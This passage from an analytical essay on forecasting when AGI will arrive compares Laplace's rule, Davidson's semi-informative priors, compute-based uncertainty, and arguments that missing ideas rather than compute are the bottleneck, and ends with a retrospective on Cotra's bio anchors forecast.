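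These results are much closer together than 10% and 36%, because the rule needs no ceiling and the long record of failure lowers both. The remaining gap again comes from the assumed growth in compute. Compute grew by 25 orders of magnitude in 70 years, an average of 0.36 a year. If the next ten years match that average, compute gains 3.6 orders and the rule gives 12% whether it counts years or orders of magnitude. Growth of seven orders raises the compute answer to 21%. On the slow path, growth of 2.4 orders lowers it to 8%, which is below the calendar answer.

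### Choosing the length of a trial

Laplace's rule doesn't determine how long a trial should be. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also pass without an earthquake. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the probability approaches 1/2.

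The seismologists disagree because they started from different assumptions without noticing. The first assumed an even chance of an earthquake in any given decade, while the second assumed an even chance in any given year, which makes a decade without an earthquake very unlikely.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with continuous time, in which events arrive at an unknown average rate. They look for a starting distribution over this rate that stays the same whether a forecaster measures time in days or in centuries. The only one that does gives every order of magnitude of the rate equal weight. Requiring that units not matter therefore leads back to a log-uniform distribution, here over the rate of arrival, even when the data are a count of years.

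That distribution has a technical defect. It has no upper or lower limit, so its total is infinite, and if nobody has yet observed a success it gives the absurd result that success will never come. They repair it by adding one imaginary success. After T years without the event, the chance of another t years without it is then

1 / (1 + t/T).

For AGI this gives 10/80, or 12.5%, almost the same as Laplace's rule with yearly trials. For five orders of magnitude after 25 failures, it gives 17%. Switching from years to months doesn't change the new formula's result, because a month is always the same fraction of a year. The choice between counting years and counting orders of magnitude still matters, because the number of orders of magnitude covered in a year has changed.

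The choice of scale also matters for the probability of success. According to a discussion of *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Laplace spreads ignorance evenly over that probability. Someone could as easily spread it evenly over the odds, or their logarithm, and would get different predictions.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. The formula's imaginary success makes very low rates unlikely before any evidence comes in. Seventy years is not long for a goal as ambitious as AGI, so the warning probably applies.

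### Davidson's correction

To address this problem, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much time, labour and compute had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what that person should expect. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

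He found that, after 64 years of failure to build AGI, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depended on the trivial choice of how long a trial lasts. Two-year trials would have lowered the 91% to 83%, and monthly trials would have raised it to 99%.

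His remedy was to choose a lower chance of success for the first trial, using what people know about other ambitious projects. Call that chance 1/N. With his preferred setting for how quickly failure should change a forecaster's mind, the chance of success in the next t trials after n failures is

t / (N + n + t − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. Davidson favoured 300 for yearly trials, so a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next 16 is 16/379, or 4%. At the end of 2026, with ten of those years left, the same calculation gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

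The estimate depends mostly on N, and the evidence for N is thin. He considered 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals that a serious research field had set out to achieve, with a median time to success of 75 years. Depending on how much he adjusted for the bias towards successful fields, this pointed to anything from 1/50 to 1/300, with 1/3000 as a lower limit. Famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He called all of his arguments for particular values fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 1.5% at the low end and 9% at the high end.

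A low probability from this method mostly reflects how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it. If a forecaster in 1956 already expected AGI to take centuries, 64 years of failure would be unsurprising and should change the forecast little. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives a probability much below 5% must have started out expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years, unless they have evidence that his method leaves out.

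### When the clock starts

A forecaster who counts years also has to choose a starting year. Under Laplace's rule, Davidson found that starting in 1800 lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 to 7%, while starting in 2000, roughly when brain-scale computing became affordable, raised it to 43%. The choice matters less with his lower first-trial chance, but someone could still argue that people have been trying to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation. With a start in 5000 BC and a first-trial chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2%.

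He rejected this because the world changed far more slowly in antiquity, so an ancient year shouldn't count as much as a modern one. He tried weighting each year by population, by economic growth and by technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rose to about 3%.

This correction is sensible, but it gives up the pure calendar view. Once a forecaster accepts that a Bronze Age year provides less evidence than a twentieth-century year because less was happening, it is hard to insist that 2005 and 2025 count equally. A defender of that view would need to explain why differences in the pace of progress matter over millennia but not over decades.

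### Counting researchers and compute

Davidson extended the method to trials defined by research inputs. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If the number of researchers grows by the same percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, so the calendar-time version is a special case.

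To set the chance per trial, he assumed that his yearly figure was right for a typical field, in which research labour grows by 4.3% a year. Judging by the number of papers, research labour in AI seemed to be growing by about 11%. A year of AI research therefore contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This increased the number of past failures but also the number of expected future trials, and the central estimate rose from 4% to 8%.

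In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert between compute and labour, he used evidence from image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research effort as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

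He then had to guess how large training runs would become by 2036. He expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold from 2020 and considered top budgets of $100 million and $100 billion. With his central settings, these budgets gave a 7% and a 13% probability of AGI by 2036. Giving half the weight to a later start, when brain-scale computing became affordable, brought his central estimate to 15%.

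| Trial | Low estimate by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall forecast, he gave each type of trial an initial weight of 30% and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights to account for the failure to build AGI so far. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (1% to 18% under other plausible settings) and a 20% probability by 2100.

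His smaller budget is already out of date. It implies that the largest run of 2036 will use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 had almost reached that amount by 2025. Even on the slow path from Grok 4, compute in 2036 would be about 200 times that amount. Someone rerunning his calculation today would therefore put much more weight on the larger budget.

### Why the compute trials still give a low number

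Shulman's argument and Davidson's compute trials use the same logarithmic scale, but the first suggests a probability of a third or a half and the second suggests 15% or less. The difference comes from the exchange rates between compute and research effort. In a typical field, total research effort doubles about every 16.5 years, and each doubling counts for as much as five doublings of compute, so one order of magnitude of compute is worth about 11 ordinary years of research.

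Between the compute that one dollar bought in 1956 and Grok 4, developers have crossed about 21 orders of magnitude, which makes roughly 230 ordinary years of failure. The next five orders add 55. With N at 300, their chance of producing AGI is

55 / (300 + 230 + 55 − 1) ≈ 9%.

An even spread over 14 orders of magnitude gives the next five orders 36%. The difference arises almost entirely because the even spread puts no probability above Cotra's figure for evolution. Under these settings, the 14 orders up to that figure hold only 23% of the probability, and the other 77% is on AGI needing more compute than that or never arriving. If a forecaster cuts off everything beyond Cotra's figure and scales up the rest, the next five orders get 42%, slightly more than with an even spread.

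He listed this limitation himself. His framework leaves out any knowledge of a point by which developers will probably have succeeded, so it can't express a log-uniform distribution. That omission makes sense for someone who has been in isolation since 1956. But a person who finds Shulman's ceiling convincing has information that the isolated person lacks, so they should assign a higher probability, while a person who doubts the ceiling has a good argument for a probability closer to 9%, without counting years.

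The framework also excludes all evidence about how capable AI has become. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term predictions too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI.

### Who holds the calendar view

No named author seems to defend the pure calendar view. Davidson comes closest to working it out in full, but he put less than a third of his initial weight on the version that counts each year as a trial. Before 2020, Barnett had the impression that AI was 10 to 100 years away, which is a rough calendar range, but he later made compute-based forecasts. Sevilla and Erdil offer a rule for counting time, but they apply it to earthquakes rather than AGI.

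The case for spreading ignorance over calendar time persists mainly as a habit of thought. Many people who hear that AGI might arrive within ten years reply that nobody knows, and they mean that it probably won't. They treat spreading probability thinly over a long future period as the default for anyone who is uncertain.

### Whether doubt should push the median later

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents this reasoning through a fictional character called Humbali. Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, and so assigns more probability to each of the coming years. This makes Yudkowsky's distribution less spread out, as measured by its lower entropy. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky should flatten his distribution to the extent that he might be wrong, which would move his median later.

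Yudkowsky replies that the argument proves too much. Suppose someone reasons that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. The resulting distribution has a median 50,000 years away and is far flatter than Humbali's. But it also implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit sounds overconfident.

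The 50,000-year forecast is almost exactly what the time-invariant rule produces with the first humans as the starting point. The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within the next 50,000 years, 2% within the next thousand, and 0.02% within the next ten. A person could follow a respectable rule for expressing ignorance and end up nearly certain that AGI won't arrive in their lifetime.

Humbali then retreats to saying that a median of 30 years is about as uncertain as anybody can be, since a later median would mean confidence that AGI won't come within 30 years and an earlier one would mean confidence that it will. But any median could be defended this way, including 10 years or 300.

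A simpler problem with the claim that doubt makes the median later is that the effect depends on the original forecast. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive between 80 and 100 years from now has a median of 90 years. If this person becomes less confident and spreads the probability evenly over the next 100 years, the median falls to 50 years and the chance of AGI in the next ten years rises from zero to 10%. Spreading out the probability makes the median later only for people who expected AGI early, so general doubt can't be a reason for everyone to expect AGI sooner either.

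Maximizing entropy doesn't provide a neutral standard either, because the result depends on the choice of scale, just as an even spread does. The flattest distribution over a cube's edge length is not the flattest over its volume. Without an end date, no distribution over years is the flattest, because a forecaster can always spread the probability over a longer future.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the readers who answered his challenge to refute Humbali. Soares asked what kind of mistake a forecaster might have made. If they failed to think of the right hypothesis, they may still be able to predict some of its features, and should correct for those. If they made an error in their calculations, they should move back towards what they believed before doing them. Soares thought those earlier beliefs should favour simple hypotheses,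 which needn't mean spreading probability evenly over years. The main advantage of his answer over Humbali's is that it leaves open which way the median should move, since that depends on which mistake is likely.

The commenter davidad was more sympathetic to outside forecasts. He thought Yudkowsky made no mistake in ignoring the estimates from biology, since Yudkowsky had his own intuitive model, but that someone with no idea how AGI might come about would do well to start from Open Philanthropy's distribution. This is probably the best version of Humbali's advice. An ignorant person would adopt a particular forecast that someone has argued for, and that forecast spreads its uncertainty over compute.

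### Broad in years and heavy in the near term

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have a broad distribution over the arrival of transformative AI. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He puts 10% on its arrival within 3 years, about 20% within 5 years and 50% by 2038, and leaves 10% for more than 100 years from now. His distribution is more concentrated in the near term than the low, flat line people often picture when they think of a broad distribution.

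The range is very wide, but Ord's probability is concentrated at the near end. He gives each year between 2031 and 2038 about 4 percentage points, and each year from then until the 2120s less than half a point on average. If his cumulative probability rises steadily between the dates he names, it reaches about 40% by the end of 2036.

Kokotajlo's distribution has a similar shape. His most likely year for AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, and his median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord calculates that this distribution implies a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The median alone leaves out most of this uncertainty, and the range doesn't show that 63% of the probability falls before 2033.

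Neither man based these numbers on ignorance. Ord favors a broad distribution because well-informed people disagree and the evidence can't settle the matter, and the people he has in mind have watched AI improve for years. Their forecasts can't show that someone who knows nothing should expect AGI soon.

The choice of scale matters a lot even when two people agree on the range. Ord's limits are 3 and 100 years, with 10% of the probability before the lower limit and 10% after the upper. Spreading the remaining 80% evenly over the years in between gives a 16% chance that AGI arrives within ten years. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time gives 37%, close to Ord's own figure, because the interval from 3 to 10 years then gets as much probability as the interval from 30 to 100.

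## Whether AI progress follows compute, ideas or elapsed time

Whether forecasters should spread probability over orders of magnitude of compute or over years depends partly on what is holding AGI back. If developers know roughly how to build AGI and lack only compute, faster growth in compute brings it sooner, so forecasters should count orders of magnitude. If developers lack an idea, and such ideas arrive at a steady rate regardless of the computers available, the annual probability stays constant and forecasters should count years. Some of the work may also take years no matter how much compute and talent go into it.

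### Compute, labour and time

In a comment under Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, Shulman attributed most progress in AI to compute, human research effort and serial time, meaning the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. He thought a forecast should use all three but give compute "pride of place", because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. He also credited compute with part of what researchers seem to achieve on their own, because it lets them run more experiments and makes algorithms that need a lot of compute worth developing.

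The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that algorithms can improve even when the amount of labour stays constant. A field with the same hundred researchers every year still accumulates discoveries, so ideas could have contributed a great deal even though the number of researchers grew slowly. Shulman answered that other evidence can separate the effects of hardware and software. People have run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, and have observed what happened when compute suddenly became easier to get, as when graphics chips became usable for general computing. He thought these comparisons showed that hardware contributed more, though software also contributed.

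Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, made one such comparison for chess, using Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. A team could have won that tournament using modern algorithms and about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute, or using the old algorithms on modern hardware for far less than a thousandth of what Fritz's compute cost. Software had therefore contributed about 1.7 orders of magnitude and hardware more than 3. But software looked far more important when Christiano considered how to reach the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level by using more compute.

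A forecast of AGI resembles the second comparison, since it concerns a level that no program has reached. Kosoy asked whether Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of compute. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm makes good use of compute only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Performance would then keep rising with compute, but Kosoy pointed out that this assumes researchers always find the next algorithm soon after the compute becomes available. She also saw no reason why the relation between compute and performance should stay smooth from one kind of algorithm to the next.

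Her objection affects the definition of the compute requirement. If the methods of 2026 stop improving short of AGI, no amount of compute is enough, and a requirement defined by those methods has no finite value. A forecaster can define the requirement by later methods instead, but then has to estimate when those methods will arrive.

### How much compute new algorithms need

If more compute leads to better algorithms, compute and ideas are partly the same input. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that two changes account for 88% of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, counted in orders of magnitude. Developers replaced LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, with transformers, and they adopted the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both changes save more compute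 at larger scales, so what looks like steady yearly invention may largely reflect the growth of training runs.

Ideas still mattered, because without the invention of the transformer, developers would have got much less from the same compute using LSTMs. But if these figures are right, two ideas five years apart accounted for most of the gains, and the gain from each increased as compute grew.

Finding an idea may take much less compute than exploiting it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who criticised Cotra's forecast.) Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute used per innovation doubled every year. Frontier training runs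 grew about fivefold a year, so developing such an innovation took less and less compute relative to a frontier training run. He also estimated that researchers could still have developed half of the innovations under either of two limits, one set at the compute used to train GPT-2 and the other at eight H100 chips.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations by whether they help at small scale. The transformer depended on large amounts of compute, as did the mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Techniques such as FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation, improve even very small models.

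Together these results suggest that many improvements take little compute to discover, but the few most important ones help only at large scale. If so, researchers would still make many small discoveries during a compute slowdown, but they would achieve fewer large gains. All three papers study improvements to language models, so they are weak evidence about how much compute it would take to find a quite different kind of idea, if AGI needs one.

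### The case that ideas are missing

In the essay, Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how fast compute and knowledge about intelligence grow, and on how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of compute, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and he thought people knew almost nothing about how it changes the compute requirement. He compared their position to knowing his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

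This is a strong objection to naming a year, but Shulman needs only a probability distribution over the compute requirement. It is a more serious problem for his premise that past failures show only that developers used too little compute. Yudkowsky was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind as capable as a human's using fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. Charlie Steiner, a commenter who agreed with Shulman that hardware is informative, thought better software might still change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude. If either is right, today's computers may already be powerful enough. A forecaster who gives no probability to amounts of compute below the frontier is assuming that developers tried those amounts with the right ideas.

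In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the fullest case that ideas are the bottleneck. By AGI he means AI that can form new concepts for itself, as children do, instead of copying them from people. He thinks this probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He argues that a person might never have such an idea, or might have one with luck, and that only a great genius would have several, so ten times as much free time wouldn't produce these ideas ten times as fast.

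He also thinks that success at more and more tasks is poor evidence that current methods will lead to AGI. Someone who watched carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight might predict that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but engineers needed several other technologies to build them. In his view, language models improved so quickly because developers trained them on a large stock of human writing, which developers can't use twice.

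Benson-Tilsen, who has also replied directly to Shulman's argument, accepts that scaling up the inputs to AI research should bring AGI closer, but only if all the necessary inputs grow. The number of people doing original work on the nature of intelligence has grown much less than compute, since many new researchers scale up, apply or vary existing ideas, and extra people barely speed up work that has to happen in sequence. He broadly agrees that evolution would produce AGI on a large enough computer, but he expects the first attempts to stall early. He also suspects that the shortcuts meant to reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution would remove some of what made the real process work. If so, the upper end of Shulman's range would depend on ideas as well as compute.

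Demski replied that AI developers had already changed course twice when simple scaling gave disappointing results, first by training models to hold conversations and then, roughly two years later, by training them to reason. He added that a failed experiment loses them only time and money. He also thought AI research was short of people to carry out ideas more than it was short of ideas. A professor may need thirty years and several generations of students to build one design, so even a system that could only combine and implement published ideas might speed up research enormously.

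These replies didn't fully restore his confidence. He began with about a 50% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI that does almost anything better than humans can, by around 2030, and ended nearer 30%. He would put the chance at no more than 10% if the only change between July 2025 and July 2030 were a 568-fold increase in the size of training runs. That increase is 2.75 orders of magnitude, which would get about 20% if probability were spread evenly over 14 orders of magnitude. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, but the comparison shows that a person can expect very capable AI soon while trusting the compute argument less than its defenders do.

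Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%. He called his position fairly uninformed and said that such a position implies long timelines. Demski objected that the same reasoning would have implied that bridges were a long way off even when people were about to build the first one. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. If the probability of the missing ideas arriving is spread evenly over 100 years, they have a 10% chance of arriving within ten. If it is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from one year to 100, the chance is 50%. So ignorance about ideas alone doesn't imply long timelines, any more than ignorance about compute implies short ones.

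The two men also disagree about what happens if growth in compute stalls. Demski expects the annual probability of AGI to fall sharply after 2030. Benson-Tilsen considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, because he expects some researchers to return to looking for new ideas after a stall.

### Work that takes years

Carlsmith lowered his estimate for 2030 from 25% to 20% because some of the work would take years regardless of compute. Engineers would have to build the systems, design experiments and learn from the results, while others collected the data and institutions agreed to pay. He noted that assuming "today's techniques" could rule out only breakthroughs, or could also rule out the ordinary work of getting existing techniques to run at a new scale. Only the first meaning gives a sensible forecast, and that forecast has to allow time for the ordinary work.

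He also questioned whether developers would spend $50 billion on one training run by 2030, even if that amount would be enough. In Kokotajlo's thought experiment computers become faster, but in reality much of the extra compute comes from larger budgets, and investors may want to see impressive results before they approve each increase.

The deduction removes a fifth of his estimate. If the probability is spread evenly and compute grows steadily, a fixed two-year delay also removes a fifth of a ten-year forecast, because only compute that developers acquire in the first eight years can lead to AGI in time. This lowers the 36% from the earlier example to 29%. The delay affects short forecasts most, removing two-thirds of the probability from a three-year forecast but under a tenth from a 25-year one. Nobody seems to have measured how long the delay is.

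### Cheap compute for other approaches

Compute may matter even if language models are a dead end. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant argued that without language models there was no good reason to expect AGI within ten years, since neuroscientists had studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm. Another replied that researchers had only recently been able to afford many experiments that each use as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. That is very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's training took. This commenter estimated that this much compute cost around $200,000 at the time and would cost around $30,000 five years later.

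If AGI becomes feasible around when many researchers can afford such experiments, someone is likely to succeed by a new route in the coming decade. The commenter didn't think this argument alone should raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%, and gave about 20% if progress with language models fizzled out. The first participant asked why the relevant amount of compute should be that of one lifetime rather than something closer to that of all of evolution. The commenter put some weight on both, but less on evolution because it was so inefficient.

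On this argument, compute is a tool for finding ideas. The number of people who can afford to try something unusual matters more than any single frontier run, so the price of compute is more informative than the size of the largest run. A ceiling on budgets would also matter less, because compute keeps getting cheaper after the largest budgets stop growing.

### Needing both compute and an idea

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose AGI needs enough compute and also one missing idea. Compute reaches the requirement within ten years with a probability of 5/14, or 36%, as before. The idea is equally likely to turn up in any year in which nobody has found it yet, and the average wait is 15 years. That wait is invented for illustration. The chance that somebody finds the idea within ten years is

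1 − e^(−10/15) ≈ 49%.

If having enough compute and finding the missing idea are independent, the chance of both is 0.36 × 0.49, or about 18%. This assumes that an idea is missing. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that developers already have every idea they need should average 36% and 18%, which gives 27%.

Requiring an idea as well as compute lowers the chance of AGI most in the early years. When only compute is required, the chance is 3.6% in the first year and 5.3% in the tenth if AGI hasn't arrived by then. When both are required, these fall to 0.2% and 3.4%. The two requirements are unlikely to both be met in the first year, but after nine years one of them may well have been met already.

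The table varies the assumptions. In each row, compute again grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and 14 orders remain.

| Assumption | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Compute is enough, with no idea missing | 36% |
| One idea is missing, and its arrival is independent of compute | 17% |
| Three ideas are missing and come one after another, with an average wait of 5 years each | 12% |
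| The average wait is equally likely to be 15 years or 150 | 10% |
| The search can start only once there is enough compute | 10% |
| Growing compute doubles the rate at which researchers find the idea | 26% |
| The idea arrives as soon as there is enough compute | 36% |
| The idea is essential and also lowers the requirement by three orders | 28% |
| The idea isn't essential but lowers the requirement by three orders | 46% |

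Three ideas are less likely to all arrive early than a single idea whose average wait equals their total, because all three searches would have to go quickly. Benson-Tilsen suggested distributions of this shape for his own forecast. A forecaster evenly split between an average wait of 15 years and one of 150 gives a single idea a 28% chance of arriving within a decade, compared with 49% for a forecaster sure of 15 years. The compute argument provides no evidence about which average wait is right.

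The probability depends on how compute affects the search for the right algorithm. If compute helps researchers search, the probability rises from 17% towards 36%, reaching 36% if they always find the algorithm as soon as they have enough compute for it, as Xu's picture implies. If they can't begin a useful search until they have enough compute, the search time is added to the wait for compute, and the probability falls to 10%. The writer Gwern described something like this in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. Deep learning didn't take off as soon as sufficiently cheap computers appeared around 2010, because researchers still had to learn how to use them.

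An idea that lowers the requirement can raise the probability above 36%. In the last row of the table, developers reach AGI without the idea if the requirement is at most five orders of magnitude away, and with it if the requirement is at most eight. The calculation is

5/14 + 3/14 × 0.49 ≈ 46%.

To avoid counting the idea twice, a forecaster should use this row only with a growth rate that leaves it out.

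If compute grows by 2.4 orders of magnitude instead of five, the basic result falls from 17% to 8%. But if computers are already powerful enough and only the idea is missing, the probability stays at 49% whether or not compute grows. The chance of AGI is then about 6% in each year that begins without it, as a forecaster who counts years would assume. The calendar view is therefore reasonable if ideas are the only obstacle and the search for them continues at a constant pace.

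### If AI does the research

The pace may not stay constant, because AI can take over some of the search. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will help but doubts that it will speed up the relevant research by much more than a factor of two. He compares research to a program that spends half its running time on one task and a quarter on each of two others. If a programmer makes the first task 50 times faster, the whole program runs about twice as fast. Speeding up that task further achieves almost nothing, because the other two take as long as before. He thinks AI does very well at some parts of research and much worse at having deeply original ideas.

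Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues that AI systems probably couldn't suddenly accelerate progress through better software alone, because they would still need compute for experiments and data from the real world. It extrapolates AI's economic impact to estimate that AI will be able to do all remote work in about a decade, but says the trends behind that estimate will probably slow. If experiments are the bottleneck, the supply of compute limits research even when AI does all the thinking. By contrast, Demski's picture of professors waiting decades for their students suggests that AI could speed up research by removing that delay.

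Suppose AI speeds up the search for the missing idea after five years. If it doubles the pace, as Benson-Tilsen allows, the chance of finding the idea within the decade rises from 49% to 63%, and the chance of AGI rises from 17% to 23%. If it makes the search ten times faster, somebody almost certainly finds the idea, and the chance of AGI rises to 35%. The chance of AGI can't exceed 36% unless the compute requirement falls. If the idea also lowers that requirement by a factor of 1,000, the chance of AGI with the tenfold speed-up is 56%.

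Like continued fast growth in compute, the speed-up matters only if the compute requirement is within reach. In those cases, AI is probably also closest to doing research by itself. A forecaster who expects a large speed-up only if AGI is near in compute terms can therefore use the 35% without multiplying it by a further probability that the speed-up happens. Someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that original ideas are the hard part has no such reason to link the speed-up to how near AGI is in compute terms, since a system could be very close in compute and still be unable to produce the original ideas that the search requires.

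## What the argument would have said in the past and what the evidence says now

Carlsmith wondered what people in earlier eras, without hindsight, would have predicted using the method in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. This doubt applies to the whole argument from broad uncertainty. If somebody in 1970 or 1990 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that AGI was probably near, the conclusion deserves little trust today.

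### The argument in earlier decades

Kokotajlo replied that the argument wouldn't have predicted AGI soon. Before 2010, even a person who was 80% sure that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough would have expected developers to cross only one or two of them per decade, not five or six. They would also have had little reason to be 80% sure, because there were no scaling trends to extrapolate. Kokotajlo thought that leading AI experts in 2010, given a description of GPT-7, would have doubted that it could produce grammatical English. He thought a very well-informed person might have started to reach short timelines around 2015. He conceded that Neuromorph and Skunkworks do badly on this test, since people could have made much the same case for them decades ago.

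The even spread lets us put numbers on his reply. In the table below, the ceiling is Cotra's figure for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the compute requirement is certain to fall below it. Frontier compute comes from Sevilla and colleagues' fitted trend, except for 2020, where it is GPT-3's training compute. Each forecaster assumes that compute will keep growing at the rate of the time, 0.17 orders of magnitude a year until 2010 and 0.63 in 2020. The table leaves out gains from better algorithms.

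| Year of forecast | Frontier compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude left | Growth expected over ten years | Chance of AGI in those ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3 × 10⁷ | 33.5 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 1990 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 30.1 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 2010 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 26.7 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 17.5 | 6.3 | 36% |

Kokotajlo was right that the argument would not have implied a high probability of near-term AGI in the earlier decades. The probability barely changes for forty years and then rises sixfold, mostly because compute started to grow faster.

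The 2010 forecast looks good partly because the forecaster was wrong about compute. Frontier compute grew by 9.2 orders of magnitude over the next ten years, rather than the 1.7 the forecaster expected. Anyone who had foreseen this growth would have put 34% on AGI by 2020. A person in 1970 who knew the future path of compute would have put 48% on AGI within fifty years. An event with a probability of a third or a half often fails to happen, so these misses count only slightly against the even spread. But the even spread has no successes either, and its record is too short to show whether a figure like 36% is about right.

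The table still relies on some hindsight. Nobody in 1970 had Cotra's estimate of evolution's compute, but this matters little, since moving the ceiling by ten orders of magnitude either way gives a probability between 4% and 7%. The choice to count compute is a bigger problem, because a forecaster in 1990 had not seen neural networks improve steadily with scale and could reasonably have counted years or missing ideas instead.

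### The orders crossed since GPT-3

Training compute grew by 3.2 orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to Grok 4, going by Epoch AI's estimate. With 17.5 orders left in 2020, each had a 5.7% chance of containing the requirement. Crossing 3.2 of them without reaching AGI removes

3.2 × 5.7% ≈ 18%

of the probability. The other 82% now has to add up to 100%, so the share of each remaining order rises to

5.7% / 0.82 ≈ 7.0%.

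The next five orders of magnitude therefore hold 35% of the probability, up from 29% in 2020.

The share rises only because the range has a ceiling. Laplace's rule has no ceiling, and under it, counting from 1952, the same failures lower the probability for the next five orders of magnitude from 20% to 18%. If a forecaster accepts the ceiling but in 2020 gave a 10% chance that no amount of compute below it would work, that chance should now be 12%, and the probability for the next five orders of magnitude rises from 26% to 31%.

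The update is larger if the requirement assumes 2020 methods, because gains from better algorithms then count too. They add three orders of magnitude of effective compute, using the round figure from earlier, and bring the total crossed to 6.2. This removes 35% of the original probability and raises the share for each remaining order of magnitude to 8.8%.

Kokotajlo also thought the 2020s were special because training runs would grow from about 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP and networks would come to have roughly as many connections as a human brain. He thought this range was unusually likely to contain exciting developments. It did, but developers have now passed its upper end without building AGI. Someone who added extra probability to this range in 2020 must now remove all of it. If the rest of their distribution was even, they end up with the same 7.0% per order of magnitude as someone whose whole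 distribution was even.

### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten blog, February 2026) examines why Cotra's median of about 2052 now looks roughly twenty years too late. He thought most of her controversial assumptions had held up well. AI improved mainly because developers used more compute, and progress was smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Her main error was her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow.

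Alexander relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Epoch AI's data with Cotra's forecast and with a 2023 model by Davidson that added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute contributed a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0, whereas the forecasters had expected only 1.3 from algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, faster algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

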